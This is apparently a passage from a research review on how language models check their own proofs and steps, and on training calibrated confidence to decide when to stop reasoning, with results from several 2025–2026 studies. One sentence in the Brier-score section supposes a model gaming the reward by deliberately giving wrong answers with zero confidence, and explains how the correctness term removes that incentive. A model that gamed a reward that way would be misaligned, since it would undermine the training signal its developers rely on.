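The gap between the last two columns supports checking the verifier's reasons as well as its scores. GPT-5.5 rejected nearly three-quarters of the invalid proofs, but for almost a fifth of them its explanation didn't match the real error. A system that used such an explanation to revise the proof could change the wrong step.

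A model that writes proofs well may still be bad at checking them. Claude Opus 4.8 was the second-best writer on the undergraduate problems but accepted most invalid proofs. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that training a model to solve problems didn't improve its ability to check its own solutions to the same degree, whereas training it to check them also made it better at solving.

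These proofs were harder to judge than average, because Kong and colleagues had selected ones on which repeated checks by another model disagreed. *QED* (2026), which describes a system that writes proofs for open research problems, reports a very different result. The system's checker, running on GPT-5.5, accepted only 17 of 214 candidate proofs, and experts in the relevant fields accepted all 17. If most of the other 197 were flawed, a checker that accepted 27% of flawed proofs, as GPT-5.5 did in Kong and colleagues' test, would have accepted about 50 of them. The QED checker must have been stricter, or the flaws easier to see. With only 17 acceptances, though, the true share of flawed proofs among those it accepts could still be as high as about 16%, and the figures don't show how many sound proofs it rejected.

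Models may be better at comparing two solutions than at scoring one. Singh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *V1*, found that models rating their own solutions one at a time often gave high scores to plausible mistakes. Choosing by pairwise comparison raised accuracy by up to 10%. Training one model both to write solutions and to compare them in pairs added a further 7% to 9% over standard training. However, a comparison can't show whether the better solution is good enough for the model to stop working.

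### Training a critique after each step

DeepSeekMath-V2 scores a finished proof. *Stepwise Think-Critique* has a model judge each reasoning step as it goes, which is closer to what a system needs to stop partway through a trace. The method also needs no expert graders.

The 1.5-billion-parameter model first learned the format from critiques written by GPT-5. At that stage, it approved almost everything and caught only 11.4% of its wrong answers. Further training without a reward for the critique raised this to 21.2%, and training with the reward raised it to 42.6%. The model also became more likely to reject right answers, accepting 89.8% of them instead of 98.8%.

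That is a clear improvement, but the verdicts are still a weak basis for stopping. About 29% of the model's answers in this test were wrong, and at the rates above, about 21% of the answers it approved would be wrong.

The model also got better at judging individual steps, even though the reward depends only on its verdict on the final answer. The share of wrong steps it caught rose from 31.1% to 57.3%. GPT-5-mini labeled which steps were wrong, and its labels matched those of the stronger Claude Opus 4.7 on 88% of the steps both judged. In one trace, the model approved a step that converted 3 megaparsecs to 3,000 parsecs instead of 3 million.

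Turning the critiques off left the model's accuracy at about 48%, so writing them didn't help it solve the problems it was working on. The experiments didn't use the verdicts to stop a trace early.

### Rewarding calibrated confidence

A verdict of right or wrong gives a governing module only one possible threshold. Other researchers train the model to give a probability. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, use a reward that combines correctness with a penalty called the Brier score:

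reward = correct − (stated confidence − correct)²

Here "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong answer scores −0.81 if given with 90% confidence and −0.01 if given with 10% confidence. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, the average penalty is 0.24 for stating 60% and 0.40 for stating 100%. The model therefore does best by stating the true probability.

If training used only the penalty, a model could avoid it by deliberately giving a wrong answer with 0% confidence. Adding the reward for correctness removes this incentive. A calibrated model with a probability p of being right earns an average reward of p², so answers that are more likely to be right earn more on average.

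Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one article, and tested it on HotpotQA and six other sets.

| Training reward | ECE, HotpotQA | ECE, other sets | AUROC, HotpotQA | AUROC, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Correctness and confidence | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.69 | 0.68 |

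Accuracy on HotpotQA was almost the same under both rewards, at 63.0% and 62.1%. The calibration error nearly disappeared on familiar questions but remained large on unfamiliar ones. Answers that pass a 90% confidence threshold could therefore be correct much less often on other tasks than on the training task.

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found a reason this training can fall short. Before training, three open models stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their responses. Reinforcement learning only strengthens or weakens what a model writes, so a model that almost never writes "30%" gets almost no training on when to use it.

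When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with the same reward, the calibration error fell but AUROC did not rise during training. The model mostly moved its confidence ratings among a few high values. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. The trained model still had a higher AUROC than the original on the final mathematics tests (0.82 against 0.72). *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) also found that stated confidence clusters on a few values, which right and wrong answers share, even after calibration training.

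To fix this, Wang and colleagues teach the model to use the whole confidence scale before reinforcement learning. They have it attempt each problem 50 times, then set a confidence target for each response halfway between the success rate on that problem and the response's own result (1 or 0). If 20 of the 50 attempts are right, each right response gets a target of 70% and each wrong one 20%. This directly trains the model to distinguish better from worse answers to the same problem, which a stopping rule requires. Adding this stage reduced the calibration error from 0.14 to 0.09 on mathematics and from 0.31 to 0.18 on other subjects. AUROC rose by 4 points on mathematics and 2 points on other subjects.

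These methods reward confidence in a finished answer. *RL-ARC* (2026) also trains on the confidence that a model states in its reasoning process.

Training a model to predict its confidence can shorten its reasoning without any stopping rule. In *Learning to Stop without Learning to Stop*, Hosseini, Tigalappanavara and colleagues (2026) measured confidence at each "Wait" from the token probabilities of a trial answer, much as DEER does, and trained models to predict that confidence from the trace so far. The training never rewarded brevity, and nobody asked the models for a rating during the tests, but four open models wrote 10% to 19% fewer tokens on average across mathematics, science and programming, with no significant change in accuracy. Training on shuffled confidence labels had a weaker effect or none, so the information in the labels seems to matter.

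DEER, which uses the same kind of confidence to force the model to stop reasoning, saved 55% of the tokens on Qwen3-4B in these tests but lowered its accuracy from 69.4% to 49.8%. Letting the model decide when to stop saved fewer tokens but protected accuracy much better. However, the training target was the model's own confidence, not whether its answers were right, so the training gives it no new information about errors it makes confidently.

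### What trained confidence tracks

Training on correctness may not fully solve that problem either. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten small open models to predict their accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering. They compared the predictions with two properties of each model's answers. Accuracy is the probability that the model gives to the right option. Consistency measures how strongly its probabilities favour any one option:

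consistency = 1 − entropy ÷ highest possible entropy

Accuracy and consistency can differ sharply. If a model gives a wrong option a probability of 0.97 and the other three 0.01 each, its accuracy is 0.01 but its consistency is 0.88.

Before training, the models' stated confidence had almost no correlation with accuracy (0.04). After training, the correlation was 0.73, but the researchers measured this confidence with a probe of the models' internals, so the two figures aren't fully comparable.

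The models' predictions tracked accuracy more closely than consistency when the test questions were similar to the training questions, and consistency more closely when they were not. On arithmetic, where the test and training questions were very similar, Qwen3.5-9B's predictions had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. On medical specialties absent from its training, the correlations were 0.81 and 0.94. Models trained on arithmetic also switched to tracking consistency when tested on science or medicine.

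Yax and colleagues suggest that the models combine two kinds of information. A model can learn from its record that it is good at one type of problem, as an observer could, but this helps only with similar problems. On any question, it can also use how strongly it favours one answer. A model may favour a wrong answer as strongly as a right one, so this signal can't reveal a mistake the model makes every time.

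On unfamiliar problems, a stopping rule that uses trained confidence may therefore work little better than one that checks whether repeated answers agree. A model that reliably answers 53 to the counting problem would get a high score. A developer can reduce this risk by training on problems like those the system will face, but that is hard for new research questions.

The models in the experiment answered factual or arithmetic questions without writing any reasoning, so the results may not apply fully to a system like DeepSeekMath-V2. A verifier that reads a proof line by line can find a contradiction that an estimate made in advance would miss. But if the flaw rests on a false claim that the model assigns high confidence to, all 64 checks could miss it.
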